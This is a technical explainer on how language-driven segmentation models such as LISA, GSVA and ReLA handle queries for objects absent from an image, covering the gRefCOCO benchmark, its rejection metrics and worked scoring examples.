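# How language-driven segmentation models reject queries for absent or ambiguous objects

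## Why segmentation models draw masks for objects that are not there

Image segmentation divides an image into regions according to what the pixels show. In one type, referring segmentation, a person gives a model an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and the model returns a mask, which is a grid the size of the image that marks which pixels belong to the described object. Photo editors use masks to cut things out of pictures, and robots use them to find what to grasp. Since 2023, researchers have built many referring segmentation systems around multimodal language models, which take both images and text as input.

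Many of these systems return a mask even when the phrase describes something that the image does not contain. *GSVA* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which LISA, the system being tested, is asked to segment the banana in a picture of apples and marks a piece of green apple. The request for the banana is a no-target query, and the mask on the green apple is a hallucinated mask. The correct response is abstention, or rejection, which is any output that contains no mask, whether it is an empty grid, a sentence or a special symbol.

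Later systems have this fault too. *GenSeg-R1* (Hegde, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) tested Seg-Zero and Seg-R1 on 358 no-target queries, and both models drew a mask for every one. *PROVE* (October 2026) compared several methods for linking words to image regions, and the baselines still responded to the query "car" on an image without a car.

When the queried object is present, researchers grade a mask by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by the total area they cover. If an apple fills 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000 pixels, of which 800 are correct, the two masks cover 1,200 pixels in total and the IoU is 800/1,200, or about 0.67. If the query asks for a banana that is not in the image, there is no true mask, and any mask the model draws has zero overlap. Benchmarks therefore need a separate scoring rule for such queries.

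### How LISA gets from a sentence to a mask

*LISA* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that most of this literature extends or reacts to, and *AnchorSeg* (2026) still builds on it. LISA connects a multimodal language model, LLaVA, to the image encoder and mask decoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model. A mask decoder is a network that takes numerical representations of an image and a prompt and returns a mask.

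Take the apples again. The image and the request "Can you segment the banana in this image?" enter LLaVA, which writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Lai and colleagues added one token to its vocabulary, [SEG], which stands for a request for a mask. The answer comes out as "Sure, it is [SEG]." Each token that a language model writes has an internal vector behind it, a list of several thousand numbers from the model's last layer. LISA takes the vector *v* that belongs to [SEG] and passes it through a small projection network γ, which converts it into a prompt that the decoder can use. Meanwhile SAM's encoder has turned the image into a grid of visual features *f*. The decoder *D* combines the two:

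mask = *D*(γ(*v*), *f*)

If the banana is absent, LLaVA could write an ordinary sentence without [SEG], or the decoder could mark no pixels. But the design provides no token that means "absent" and no score for whether the banana is in the picture, and the decoder runs whenever [SEG] appears. *Reasoning to Attend* (2024), a study of how the [SEG] token works, describes the answer as including the token "if the object exists", but nothing in LISA's training taught it to apply that condition.

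Xia and colleagues write that [SEG] "always calls for a segmentation mask", which is slightly too strong. After they fine-tuned LISA on data that included no-target queries, it rejected about half of such queries by returning nearly empty masks, which they defined as fewer than 50 pixels. The architecture therefore allows abstention but offers no convenient way to do it, and the original training did not teach the model to use less convenient ones, such as returning a nearly empty mask.

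### What the training data contain

LISA was trained by supervised fine-tuning, which takes a model that already has general abilities and adjusts its weights to make the correct output for each training input more probable. These adjustments reduce a quantity called the loss. LISA's loss has a text part, which is larger the lower the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and a mask part, which measures how much the predicted pixels differ from the true ones.

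In the published training recipe, every segmentation query had a target, and every correct answer to such a query contained [SEG]. These are two of the proposed causes of hallucinated masks.

Lai and colleagues drew on three kinds of public data. Semantic segmentation sets such as ADE20K and COCO-Stuff label the regions of an image by category, and the training procedure picks up to three of an image's categories and turns each into a request. Referring segmentation sets, of which the standard ones are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, supply phrases about particular objects. According to *See, Say, and Segment* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2023), RefCOCO alone has about 20,000 images, 50,000 objects and 142,000 phrases, and each phrase refers to an object in its image. The third kind is visual question answering data, where the model answers questions about an image in words, without masks.

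Lai and colleagues also built a dataset, ReasonSeg, for queries that require some inference, such as "the food with high Vitamin C". It has 1,218 samples: 239 for training, 200 for validation and 779 for testing. *StAR* (2026) criticises ReasonSeg for poor masks and reasoning errors in some samples, and for shallow reasoning. A more important limit for studying abstention is that every sample has a target mask.

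The answers were as uniform as the queries. With some variation in wording, they were "It is [SEG]" for a category and "Sure, it is [SEG]" for a phrase. LISA's training did include examples without [SEG], because the question-answering data had text-only answers. From this mixture, the model could learn to use [SEG] when asked for a mask and text alone when asked a question. Whether the object was in the picture never affected which kind of answer was correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that models trained this way will produce a mask whether or not the premise of the query is true. The imbalance has persisted. *Better, Stronger, Faster, and Broader* (2026) describes a recent model for which no-target cases are "only a small fraction" of the training data.

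These two facts probably don't explain the behaviour on their own, because some systems reject queries for absent objects without having trained on such queries. *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) tested a modular model on 10,000 phrases that matched nothing, in artificial scenes of coloured spheres and cylinders. The model handled a phrase as a chain of small operations, so "the red sphere" in a scene without spheres could produce an empty selection that carried through to the end. Its training included no such phrases, yet it returned zero pixels more than a quarter of the time.

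More recently, Hegde and colleagues trained a model that can output a "no_target" flag, but without the no-target examples that another of their models received. It still rejected 79% of no-target queries, while Seg-Zero and Seg-R1 rejected none. They attribute this to the training reward for correctly formatted answers. The comparison is imperfect because their model also starts from a newer base model, Qwen3-VL, while the other two start from Qwen2.5-VL. Still, both cases suggest that training only on queries with targets is most harmful when the system has no easy way to express an empty result.

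### Three hypotheses about the cause

The other proposed causes are hypotheses. The loss may favour guessing, fine-tuning may remove an ability the base model had, and models may respond more to the surrounding scene than to the object itself.

In *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*, Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) study a related task in which the model returns a rectangle around the object. They argue that standard training favours guessing because a random rectangle may sometimes overlap the target, while the answer "None" is always wrong.

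A small sum shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a mask that hits the target earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. The model finds a query hard, and its guess would hit 3 times in 10. If every query has a target, then:

- guessing earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average;
- abstaining earns 0.

Guessing scores higher than abstaining, even if only one guess in a hundred is correct. This can change if the training set also includes no-target queries and the model gets 1 point for abstaining on them. If a share *a* of the queries have no target, and the model cannot tell which, guessing scores 0.3 × (1 − *a*) on average and abstaining scores *a*. The two are equal when *a* = 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. For an object that the model would find 9 times in 10, the break-even share rises to about 47%. Adding a small share of no-target queries may therefore change little, unless the model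 also learns to tell them apart from the rest.

The argument only partly fits LISA, whose loss assigns penalties differently. The text loss does penalise any answer that leaves out [SEG]. The mask loss combines Dice loss and binary cross-entropy. Dice loss depends on overlap and gives an empty mask the same maximal penalty as a mask that misses the object entirely, so guessing adds no penalty. Binary cross-entropy penalises each wrongly marked pixel, so a wild guess does worse than an empty mask. Yang and colleagues support their version of the argument by reasoning about rectangles, and do not measure the effect it describes separately from that of the lack of no-target examples.

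Wu and colleagues hypothesize that segmentation training makes models lose the ability to report a missing object. They observed that LLaVA could do this before segmentation training, while LISA, which was built from it, rejected none of their no-target queries. They call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill while learning a new one. Siam (2025), in *PixFoundation*, found a wider decline. On a benchmark of 300 images with difficult visual questions, LISA answered 7.3% correctly in free text, against 27.3% for LLaVA 1.5, and GLaMM, another mask-trained model, tended to answer questions with masks. Lai and colleagues had reported that LISA avoids catastrophic forgetting and can still converse, probably because they changed only a small set of added weights in the language model and kept question-answering data in the training mixture. Siam's figures cast doubt on that claim,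 at least for hard questions.

What looks like forgetting may largely be a bias toward the answer format a model was last trained on. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained general models on five skills in sequence and found that some of the performance lost after one skill came back when they trained the next. After training on counting, a model became more likely to produce numbers even when asked to caption a picture. Much of the apparent forgetting in their models was this kind of bias. They did not test segmentation, but LISA's answer format, "Sure, it is [SEG]", is very rigid. If their finding carries over, LISA may retain some ability to detect that the banana is missing and still answer with the template.

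The base models may also have had little of this ability to lose. Yang and colleagues show Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, drawing a rectangle around an unrelated region when the object is absent. *What Sketches Tell Us about LVLMs* (2026) asked a vision-language model where to find parts that a sketch did not have. The model never answered that the part was missing. It placed "the bell of the airplane" at the top of the wing, in the same tone as its answers about real parts. Asking where something is presupposes that it exists, which may account for some of this. Lost ability could explain part of LISA's failure, but probably not all of it.

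Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, hypothesize that models draw these masks because they rely on context. Given the query "item used for watering plants" and a scene without one, models often segment a bottle, which is plausible in that setting but wrong. To test the hypothesis, Li and colleagues edited images to replace only the target with a similar object. They then compared how models handled the original image with a changed query and the changed image with the original query. On queries that name the object directly, the smaller LISA model's overlap score fell by 0.45 when the query changed but by only 0.28 when the image changed. Its masks therefore persisted more in the edited image, as expected if the model relies on context. Seg-Zero showed the opposite pattern, with its score falling by 0.44 when the query changed and 0.53 when the image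 changed. The results therefore support the hypothesis better for LISA than for segmentation models in general.

### Possible outcomes

A query to a segmentation model has five possible outcomes. Suppose that one of the apples in a picture is green and the rest are red. If the query is "the green apple", the model can mask it correctly, draw a wrong mask, or abstain. If the query is for an object that isn't there, such as a blue apple, the model can abstain or draw a mask anyway.

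| Query | Output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "the green apple" | mask on the green apple | right mask |
| "the green apple" | mask on a red apple | wrong mask |
| "the green apple" | no mask | false rejection |
| "the banana" | no mask | right rejection |
| "the banana" | mask on the green apple | hallucinated mask |

RefCOCO and ReasonSeg include only queries whose target is in the image, such as "the green apple", so they don't penalize a model for never abstaining. Such a model also makes no false rejections. Hegde and colleagues gave Seg-Zero and Seg-R1 642 queries with targets, and neither model rejected any of them. A model that always abstained would get every no-target query right, so the false-rejection rate and the accuracy on no-target queries mean little unless they are reported together.

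### Absent, mismatched and ambiguous

According to Xia and colleagues, a query can lack a target because the object is absent or because the query describes its attributes or location incorrectly. In an image of apples on a table, "the banana" names an absent object, "the blue apple" gives a colour that none of the apples has, and "the apple on the plate" gives the wrong location. Hegde and colleagues describe a similar attribute error, in which earlier models given the query "person with blue shirt" may mark a person in a red shirt.

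These cases vary in difficulty, and so do the test sets built from them. *Towards Robust Referring Image Segmentation* (2022), an early attempt at the problem, used five methods to generate ten negative sentences for each reference, then used the images' category labels to filter out sentences that might match something. Such sentences are in unlimited supply because any picture leaves out endless things, but many of them are easy negatives. For a picture of a cat on a chair, Wu and colleagues contrast "a pizza on the chair", typical of the older method, with "a dog on the chair", which changes only one element of a true description. The second phrase is a hard negative, meaning a no-target query close to what the image shows.

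A model can reject the pizza by checking whether anything like a pizza is in view, but to reject "the blue apple" it has to check the whole description against each apple. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models detect gross mismatches but still struggle with subtle mismatches of attribute or relation. The same pattern appears in video. *Multi-Agent Target-Existence Verification and Learned Mask Geometry Refinement* (2026), the winning entry in a video segmentation challenge, rejected every no-target phrase in validation but accepted a substantial share of them on the test set. The accepted phrases named a plausible object, and only the full description of its motion ruled it out. When one step both chose the object and judged whether it existed, a candidate of the right category swayed the judgement. Rejection rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how hard the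 negatives were.

A query can also be ambiguous because it matches too many objects rather than none. If a picture shows six apples, a user who asks for "the apple" might mean any one of them or all of them. Refusing the query would wrongly imply that there are no apples, and the most useful reply may be a question. Ambiguity also makes it harder to build datasets of queries for absent objects, because a vague phrase borrowed from one image can turn out to be true of another. *Towards Robust Referring Image Segmentation* therefore excluded sentences made up entirely of vague words.

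### Why a wrong mask can be worse than none

Xia and colleagues give the example of a robot told to cut an apple with a knife when no apple is in view. If its vision system is built on the assumption that every phrase matches something, its output is "undefined and potentially dangerous". Yang and colleagues note that an object may simply move out of the robot's field of view.

Hegde and colleagues call a confident but incorrect mask "a worse outcome than returning nothing". A program that plans a robot's grip takes the marked pixels as the object's location, and it receives a hallucinated mask in the same format as a correct one. An empty result would give the program a reason to stop, look elsewhere or ask.

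A clinician might ask a model to segment "the lesion in the left lobe" of a scan that has no lesion. If the model draws a mask anyway, the mask will have a tidy outline, and software can compute an area from it that ends up in the patient's record as if it were a real measurement. The clinician would look at the scan again if the model returned no mask.

A model should not always abstain when in doubt, because falsely rejecting a real lesion may be the most harmful error. Let *H* be the harm from a hallucinated mask and *F* the harm from a false rejection, and assume for simplicity that a mask for a present object is always right. Abstaining then does less expected harm when the probability that the object is absent is greater than *F*/(*F* + *H*). For a robot with a knife, *H* might be four times *F*, so it should stop once the chance of absence passes 20%. In a screening clinic, where a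 missed lesion might do four times as much harm as a spurious one, the threshold is 80%. Training only on queries with targets amounts to setting *H* to zero, which gives the model no reason to abstain unless it is certain the object is absent.

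## The gRefCOCO benchmark and its queries with no target

RefCOCO and related datasets pair each phrase with one object. In *GRES*, Liu, Ding and Jiang (2023) defined a wider task, generalized referring expression segmentation, in which a phrase may describe one object, several or none. In a photograph of children, "everyone except the kid in white" has several targets, and "the kid in blue" has none if no child wears blue. Each example consists of an image, a phrase, a true mask that covers every object the phrase describes, and a label for whether the phrase has no target. The true mask is empty when there is no target.

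Rejection can catch users' mistakes, and Liu and colleagues point out that it could also let someone run the same phrase over a set of photographs to find the ones that contain the object.

gRefCOCO extends RefCOCO for training and testing models on this task. It has 278,232 phrases, called expressions, for 19,994 images. Of the expressions, 80,022 have several targets, 32,202 (nearly 12%) have none, and 166,008 have a single target. Some of the single-target expressions come from RefCOCO.

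### How annotators wrote the no-target queries

When Liu and colleagues set no constraints, annotators tended to write simple, general expressions, such as "dog" for one dogless image after another. To avoid such easy negatives, they set two rules:

- The expression must have something to do with the image. "The kid in blue" is acceptable for a picture of children in other colours, but "river" is not acceptable for a picture with nothing like a river in it.
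- An annotator who can't think of such an expression may choose a deceptive one from another image in the same split of RefCOCO (training, validation or test).

A borrowed expression may happen to be true of the new image. *GREx* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of the 2023 paper, describes the check against this. A second person, the validator, sees only the image and the expression and has to select the objects the expression describes. For a no-target expression, the validator must submit an empty selection, and should also reject expressions that are irrelevant to the image. If the validator's selection differs from the annotator's, another validator tries, and an expression that fails twice is removed from the dataset.

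The resulting negatives are fairly hard. Liu and colleagues' own model failed on "man in gray shirt sitting on bed", for a picture of a man in a grey shirt sitting on a black chair very close to the bed. By contrast, Ding and colleagues note that Ref-ZOM, another dataset with no-target queries, pairs images with unrelated captions at random. gRefCOCO labels all no-target queries the same way, whether the object is missing or the query gives the wrong colour or position, so a model's rejection rate is an average over all these cases.

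### How ReLA predicts that nothing matches

Liu and colleagues also built a baseline model, ReLA, that makes a separate prediction about whether the query has a target. It isn't a multimodal language model and writes no text. An image encoder and a text encoder turn the picture and the phrase into features, and the model then works in four steps:

1. It gathers the image features into 100 regions, a 10 × 10 grid whose cells can change shape to follow the picture.
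2. Each region's features exchange information with those of the other regions and with the words of the phrase. A phrase like "the apple on the plate" needs this, because the answer depends on how two things relate.
3. For each region *n*, the model predicts a mask *M*ₙ and a probability *x*ₙ that the region contains a target. The output mask is the weighted sum of the regional masks, *M* = Σ *x*ₙ*M*ₙ.
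4. It averages the features of all 100 regions and uses the average to predict the no-target label. If the prediction is "no target", the model discards the mask from step 3 and returns an empty one.

If the query is "the banana" and the picture shows only apples, the regional masks may still combine into a mask on a green apple, but the no-target prediction can override it. This prediction has its own loss, so training directly penalizes the model for misjudging whether the target is present.

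### Scoring queries that have no true mask

Liu and colleagues use two rates to measure rejection. N-acc (no-target accuracy) is the share of no-target queries that the model rejects. T-acc (target accuracy) is the share of queries with a target that the model does not reject. T-acc does not measure mask quality, so for the query "the green apple", a mask on a red apple counts as much as a perfect mask on the green one.

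Two further scores combine rejection with mask quality. The first, gIoU, is the average IoU over all queries. For a no-target query, Liu and colleagues set the IoU to 1 if the model returns an empty mask and to 0 otherwise.

The other score, cIoU, divides the total number of overlapping pixels across the dataset by the total area of the unions. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unlocking the Potential of MLLMs in Referring Expression Segmentation*, correctly rejecting a no-target query does not affect cIoU because it adds no pixels to either total, while a hallucinated mask adds its whole area to the union and nothing to the intersection. A large hallucinated mask therefore lowers cIoU more than a small one, whereas both count as 0 in gIoU.

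These definitions require a rejection to have no marked pixels, so one stray pixel would turn a correct rejection into a hallucinated mask. This would harshly penalize models with no rejection output, which can reject a query only by leaving the mask empty. For such models, Liu and colleagues treat any mask of fewer than 50 pixels as empty. Kim, Lee and Kwak (2026), in *Improving Target Presence and Plurality Recognition for Generalized Referring Image Segmentation*, give this threshold as about 0.02% of the image. The rule can also erase a correct mask on a very small object, which then counts as a false rejection.

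### A worked example

Suppose a test has ten queries, six for objects that are present and four for absent ones. Every mask a model draws for a present object has an IoU of 0.7. To calculate cIoU, suppose also that every object and every drawn mask covers 850 pixels. A mask and its target then share 700 pixels and cover 1,000 between them.

| Behaviour | N-acc | T-acc | gIoU | cIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
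| Always draws a mask | 0% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rejects 3 of 4 absent and 1 of 6 present | 75% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.52 |

The model that always draws a mask has a gIoU of (6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0)/10 = 0.42. The model that always abstains scores almost as high, (6 × 0 + 4 × 1)/10 = 0.40, even though it ignores the images. The selective model draws masks for five present objects and correctly rejects three queries, so it scores (5 × 0.7 + 3 × 1)/10 = 0.65.

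These scores depend heavily on the mix of queries. With eight present objects and two absent ones, always drawing would score 0.56 and always abstaining 0.20. With two present and eight absent, the scores would be 0.14 and 0.80. In general, if a share *a* of the queries have no target, and *q* is the average IoU on the present objects that the model doesn't reject, then

gIoU = *a* × N-acc + (1 − *a*) × T-acc × *q*

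Different combinations of these quantities can give the same gIoU. A model that drew slightly better masks (IoU 0.75), never rejected a query for a present object and rejected only two of the four queries for absent objects would also score 0.65. A robot builder and a photo editor might choose differently between that model and the selective one in the table, but they would need both N-acc and T-acc to make the choice.

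### What the first models scored

Liu and colleagues retrained several older referring segmentation models on gRefCOCO, no-target queries included, and compared them with ReLA. On the validation set the rejection results were:

| Model | How it rejects | N-acc | T-acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| MattNet | labels no candidate object as a target | 41.15% | 96.13% |
| VLT | mask under 50 pixels | 47.17% | 95.72% |
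| LAVT | mask under 50 pixels | 49.32% | 96.18% |
| ReLA, no-target prediction switched off | mask under 50 pixels | 49.96% | 96.28% |
| ReLA | no-target prediction | 56.37% | 96.32% |

Training on no-target queries helps. LISA rejects about half of them after fine-tuning but, according to Wang and colleagues, only 2.71% without it. Still, every model in the table drew masks for more than two fifths of the no-target queries, while rejecting only about 4% of the queries that had targets. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the no-target expressions are too close to what the image shows.

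Enabling ReLA's no-target prediction raised N-acc by about six points without lowering T-acc, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a dedicated classifier is desirable. Kim and colleagues found that ReLA's classifier added only 0.27 percentage points to the model's gIoU, while a perfect classifier would have added 18.04. They argue that ReLA overloads one set of features by using it both to draw the mask and to decide whether there should be one.

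### The problem with the validation file

In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (November 2026) reported that the validation split in gRefCOCO's released annotation file has no single-target expressions. Of the file's 258,836 expressions, the validation split contains 5,324 multi-target and 8,905 no-target ones. The two test splits, testA and testB, contain 5,917 and 5,646 single-target expressions. The benchmark's single-target expressions come from RefCOCO, and the release lacks those for validation. Ma and colleagues did not report a validation score because it would not follow the published protocol.

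A model that rejected every query in the released validation file would score a gIoU of 8,905/14,229, or 62.6%. It would score 23.2% on testA and 29.1% on testB. ReLA's published validation gIoU of 63.6% is one point above that validation score, and LAVT's 58.4% is below it.

The comparison is fair only if the published scores were computed on the released file, and some probably weren't. RefCOCO's own validation set has 10,834 expressions. If all of them were restored to the file, the no-target share would fall from 63% to about 36%, and the score for always abstaining would fall by the same amount. Hegde and colleagues drew 1,000 test queries from gRefCOCO's validation set, and 358 of them had no target, which is almost exactly the restored share. They may have chosen that mix deliberately, so on its own this is weak evidence that they used the fuller file.

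The analysis by Kim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A perfect classifier would raise ReLA's N-acc from 56.4% to 100%, a rise of 43.6 points. By the formula above, gIoU would then rise by at least 43.6 points times the share of no-target queries. They found a gain of 18.04 points, so that share can't have been more than about 41%, assuming that the ReLA model they analysed had its published N-acc. A file with 63% no-target queries would have produced a gain of at least 27 points.

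Published validation scores may therefore come from at least two different mixes of queries, and a difference of several gIoU points between two papers could be due to the files they used. N-acc should be safer to compare, because the no-target queries are the same in both files if the files differ only in their single-target expressions. T-acc could still change, because models may reject single-target and multi-target queries at different rates.

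### The 2026 extension and the best scores so far

*GREx* extends the benchmark to two related tasks, drawing boxes around the described objects and writing an expression for a chosen set of objects. It also gives a new total for gRefCOCO of 259,859 expressions, of which 90,064 have several targets and 34,537 have none, for the same number of images. The total is about 18,000 lower than in 2023, but there are more multi-target and no-target expressions, so the drop is in single-target expressions.

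Ding and colleagues also changed how ReLA rejects queries. The new version predicts how many targets there are, from zero to five or "more than five", and returns an empty mask if the count is zero. Counting helps a good deal when the model has to output a separate box for each object, but it makes little difference for masks, where replacing the count with a yes-or-no prediction changes gIoU by less than half a point. N-acc on the validation set is 56.29%, almost the same as in 2023, and Ding and colleagues still list no-target expressions among the problems for future work.

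Other groups have made more progress. These are N-acc figures for models that output masks:

| Source | Year | Validation | testA | testB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (ReLA) | 2023 | 56.4% | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 2025 | 73.2% | 72.4% | 65.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | 72.3% | 70.6% | 61.7% |
| *AnchorSeg* | 2026 | 76.0% | 71.8% | 68.3% |

*AnchorSeg* has the highest validation score here, almost 14 points above GSVA, Xia and colleagues' model with a rejection token. On testA, Wang and colleagues' 2025 model scores slightly higher than *AnchorSeg*.

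*ContourVLA* (October 2026) has probably passed 76% N-acc. It reports a validation gIoU of 83.5%, against 74.8% for *AnchorSeg*. If about a third of the queries have no target, a model with *AnchorSeg*'s N-acc would need an average IoU of about 0.88 on the queries with targets to reach 83.5%, and *AnchorSeg* averages about 0.74. With the released file's share of no-target queries, it would need 0.96, which is hardly plausible. *ContourVLA* may well draw better masks, but it probably also rejects more no-target queries.

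It is harder to tell how much of this progress reflects better judgement about what is in the image. The main results tables of Kim and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues give N-acc without T-acc, so readers can't see how often the models reject objects that are present. Kim and colleagues also tested their model by adding one component at a time. To address the weakness they saw in ReLA, they gave the presence decision its own learned vector, which collects information from several layers of the network. This raised N-acc by only 0.6 points, from 55.0% to 55.6%. Training the model to tell from the text whether a phrase describes one object or several produced a larger gain, bringing N-acc to 57.4%.

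The large gain came from extra training data. Only 9% of the training examples had no target, so Kim and colleagues made more by pairing images with descriptions of other images in the same batch. They did this to about 5% of the single-target examples, which raises the no-target share to roughly 12%. Many of these new negatives must have been easier than gRefCOCO's own. Kim and colleagues note that the method can produce trivial cases, such as "cake" for an image full of elephants. N-acc still rose by almost 14 points, to 71.3%.

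If 36% of the validation queries had no target, that jump should have added about 5 points to gIoU. But gIoU rose by only 3.1 points, and cIoU fell by 1.4. This implies that the model's average IoU on queries with targets fell by nearly 3 points. It may have drawn poorer masks or started to reject objects that were there. Adding synthetic multi-target examples, made by stitching images together and joining their descriptions with "and", more than made up the loss in cIoU and brought N-acc to 72.3%. Without T-acc, we can't tell whether the final model makes more false rejections than the one trained without the extra data.

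## GSVA and its rejection token

In 2023, Xia and colleagues gave LISA's design an explicit way to reject queries. Their model, GSVA (Generalized Segmentation Vision Assistant), keeps LISA's pairing of LLaVA with SAM, but its answer repeats each object the user named and follows it with either [SEG] or a new token, [REJ], which marks the object as absent.

GSVA now scores far below the best models on gRefCOCO. Its design still matters because later models have adopted the rejection token, and because Xia and colleagues tested how much each of the design's components contributes by removing it.

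### From a request to a set of masks

Suppose a picture shows several red apples and a green one, and a user asks for the banana, the blue apple and the green apple. Only the green apple is there. In GSVA's training format, the correct answer is:

> Sure, the banana:[REJ], the blue apple:[REJ], the green apple:[SEG].

The model gets from the picture to the masks in four steps:

1. LLaVA's image encoder takes a copy of the picture at 224 × 224 pixels and divides it into 256 patches. Each patch becomes a vector that the language model reads along with the words of the request.
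2. The language model writes the answer. Once it has written "the banana:", its choice of the next token decides whether the banana counts as present.
3. As in LISA, each [SEG] token prompts SAM's decoder, which returns one mask per token. SAM works from a sharper copy of the picture, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.
4. Every object marked [REJ] gets a mask of zeros. The decoder does not run for it.

LISA's answer has one [SEG] for the whole request, so a user who asks for two people may get a single ragged mask over parts of both. GSVA writes a [SEG] for each object. All these tokens share one entry in the vocabulary and differ only in the words that precede them. Xia and colleagues also tried giving eight [SEG] tokens separate entries, but the model trained badly. Its gIoU on the gRefCOCO validation set fell from 63.3% to 16.1%, and it rejected none of the no-target queries.

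### The loss and the two training stages

GSVA's loss is a weighted sum of one text part and two mask parts:

loss = 1.0 × text loss + 2.0 × binary cross-entropy + 0.5 × Dice loss

GSVA uses the same loss weights as LISA, but its text loss also covers the choice between [SEG] and [REJ]. If [REJ] is the correct token after "the banana:" and the model gives it probability *p*, that token adds −ln *p* to the loss, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 90% and 2.3 when *p* is 10%. The loss therefore penalizes a wrong choice directly, and the decoder doesn't have to learn to output an empty mask.

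LISA has to learn the same thing through its masks, where the signal is weaker. When the true mask is empty, Dice loss stays close to its maximum of 1 whether the model wrongly marks 10,000 pixels or 100, so shrinking the mask barely lowers the loss until almost no pixels are left. Binary cross-entropy falls as the mask shrinks, but it is averaged over the whole image, and 10,000 pixels are only about 1% of a 1,024 × 1,024 grid.

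Xia and colleagues trained the model in two stages. The first ran for 50,000 steps on a mixture close to LISA's, but they added gRefCOCO to the referring segmentation data and doubled that category's weight. The resulting ratio of semantic segmentation, referring segmentation, visual question answering and ReasonSeg was 9:6:3:1. The second stage made 10 passes over gRefCOCO's training set alone, at a third of the learning rate. In both stages they froze the image encoders and trained the mask decoder, the projection network, the token vocabulary and a small set of added weights in the language model.

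No-target queries were rare in the first stage. Five referring datasets together supplied 6 of every 19 samples. One of them was gRefCOCO, in which about 12% of expressions have no target. If the five datasets had equal weight, fewer than 1 query in 100 had no target, though extra weight for gRefCOCO might have doubled that share.

### How much of the gain comes from the token

These are the results on the gRefCOCO validation set for the versions with 7 billion parameters. "Fine-tuning" here means the second stage.

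| Model | N-acc before fine-tuning | N-acc after | gIoU before | gIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 2.71% | 54.67% | 32.21% | 61.63% |
| GSVA | 56.45% | 62.43% | 63.32% | 66.47% |

Before fine-tuning, GSVA's N-acc is about 54 points higher than LISA's. Fine-tuning narrows the gap to 8 points, so LISA can get much of the rejection token's benefit from further training on data with no-target queries.

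LISA scored only 2.71% even though Xia and colleagues included gRefCOCO in the first-stage training mixture for both models. GSVA learned to reject more than half of the no-target queries from this small amount of data, while LISA learned almost nothing from it. The rejection token therefore seems to speed up learning more than it raises the performance a model can eventually reach. The weak signal from LISA's mask losses may explain the difference, though Xia and colleagues did not test this.

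Their results on Ref-ZOM, whose no-target queries are mostly easier, fit this reading. Before training on that dataset, LISA rejected 72.6% of its no-target queries and GSVA 82.7%. After one epoch, the figures were 93.4% and 94.6%. Only an entirely empty mask counted as a rejection, so LISA could readily return blank masks once it had seen enough suitable examples. *Referring to Any Person* (2025) found a similar dependence on data in RexSeek, a model that locates the people a phrase describes. Without no-target training examples, RexSeek had a strong tendency to respond to descriptions that matched nobody.

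Fine-tuning did not fully remove the token's advantage. On gRefCOCO's testA split, the fine-tuned 7B GSVA still leads LISA by 15 points (65.3% against 50.0%), and the validation gap for the two 13B versions is 8 to 10 points. The scoring also slightly favors LISA, which benefits from the 50-pixel rule, while GSVA has to output [REJ].

### Why the answer names the object first

Xia and colleagues also trained versions of the 7B model without some of its components. All of these scores are from before fine-tuning:

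| Version | N-acc | gIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Full GSVA | 56.45% | 63.32% |
| No [REJ] | 30.32% | 51.57% |
| No [REJ], one [SEG] per answer | 11.96% | 44.86% |
| No [REJ], one [SEG], object not named (LISA) | 2.71% | 32.21% |
| [REJ] and several [SEG] tokens kept, objects not named | 0.00% | 21.83% |

Removing [REJ] cuts GSVA's N-acc, the share of no-target queries it rejects, by 26 points to 30%. That is still more than half of its original score and well above LISA's 2.71%. The removal has little effect on the masks themselves. If 36% of the validation queries have no target, as in the fuller version of the file, the lost rejections account for about 9 of the 12 points that gIoU loses.

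Going from several [SEG] tokens to one lowers performance by another 18 points. Part of this drop may come from less training. The version with one [SEG] could handle only one expression per answer, because training diverged when Xia and colleagues put several expressions before a single token. A model that answers for up to five objects at a time trains on more of them in the same number of steps.

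The most surprising result is in the last row, where the model has both kinds of token but gives no names in its answer, and never rejects anything. It answers a request for two objects with "Sure, [SEG], [SEG]", and has to match each token to an object by position alone. When the answer includes names, the words just before each token identify its object.

The zero probably reflects a wider failure than the loss of rejection. This version's gIoU is also below LISA's, and the gIoU formula implies an average IoU of about 0.34 on objects that are present, against 0.67 for the full model. The version with eight separate [SEG] entries failed in the same way. LISA doesn't name objects either, but it uses a single [SEG], so it doesn't have to match several tokens to objects. Names are therefore essential when an answer has several tokens, and Xia and colleagues conclude that the names tie each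 token to its object.

Adding the object's name to the answer also helps when there is nothing to match. With one [SEG] and no [REJ], it raises N-acc from 2.71% to 11.96% and gIoU by almost 13 points. A language model chooses each token based on what it has already written, so choosing the token after "the banana:" is close to answering "is there a banana?" Xia and colleagues compare predicting [REJ] to visual question answering, which LLaVA could do before it was trained to segment. Repeating the name may let GSVA draw on that earlier ability.

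Two other experiments suggest that the decision to reject is made in the language model and doesn't depend much on the rest of the system. Replacing SAM's large image encoder with the smallest one lowered gIoU by 4 points but raised N-acc slightly, to 58.6%. Changing the wording of the question had little effect on N-acc, which stayed between 56.3% and 57.0% for four phrasings, two of which were absent from the training data.

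### No threshold

GSVA has no adjustable threshold for rejection. The language model selects between [REJ] and [SEG] as it would between any other tokens. If it always takes the more probable one, the cut-off is a probability of about 50%. GSVA applies the same cut-off to the robot with a knife and the screening clinic, though they need very different ones.

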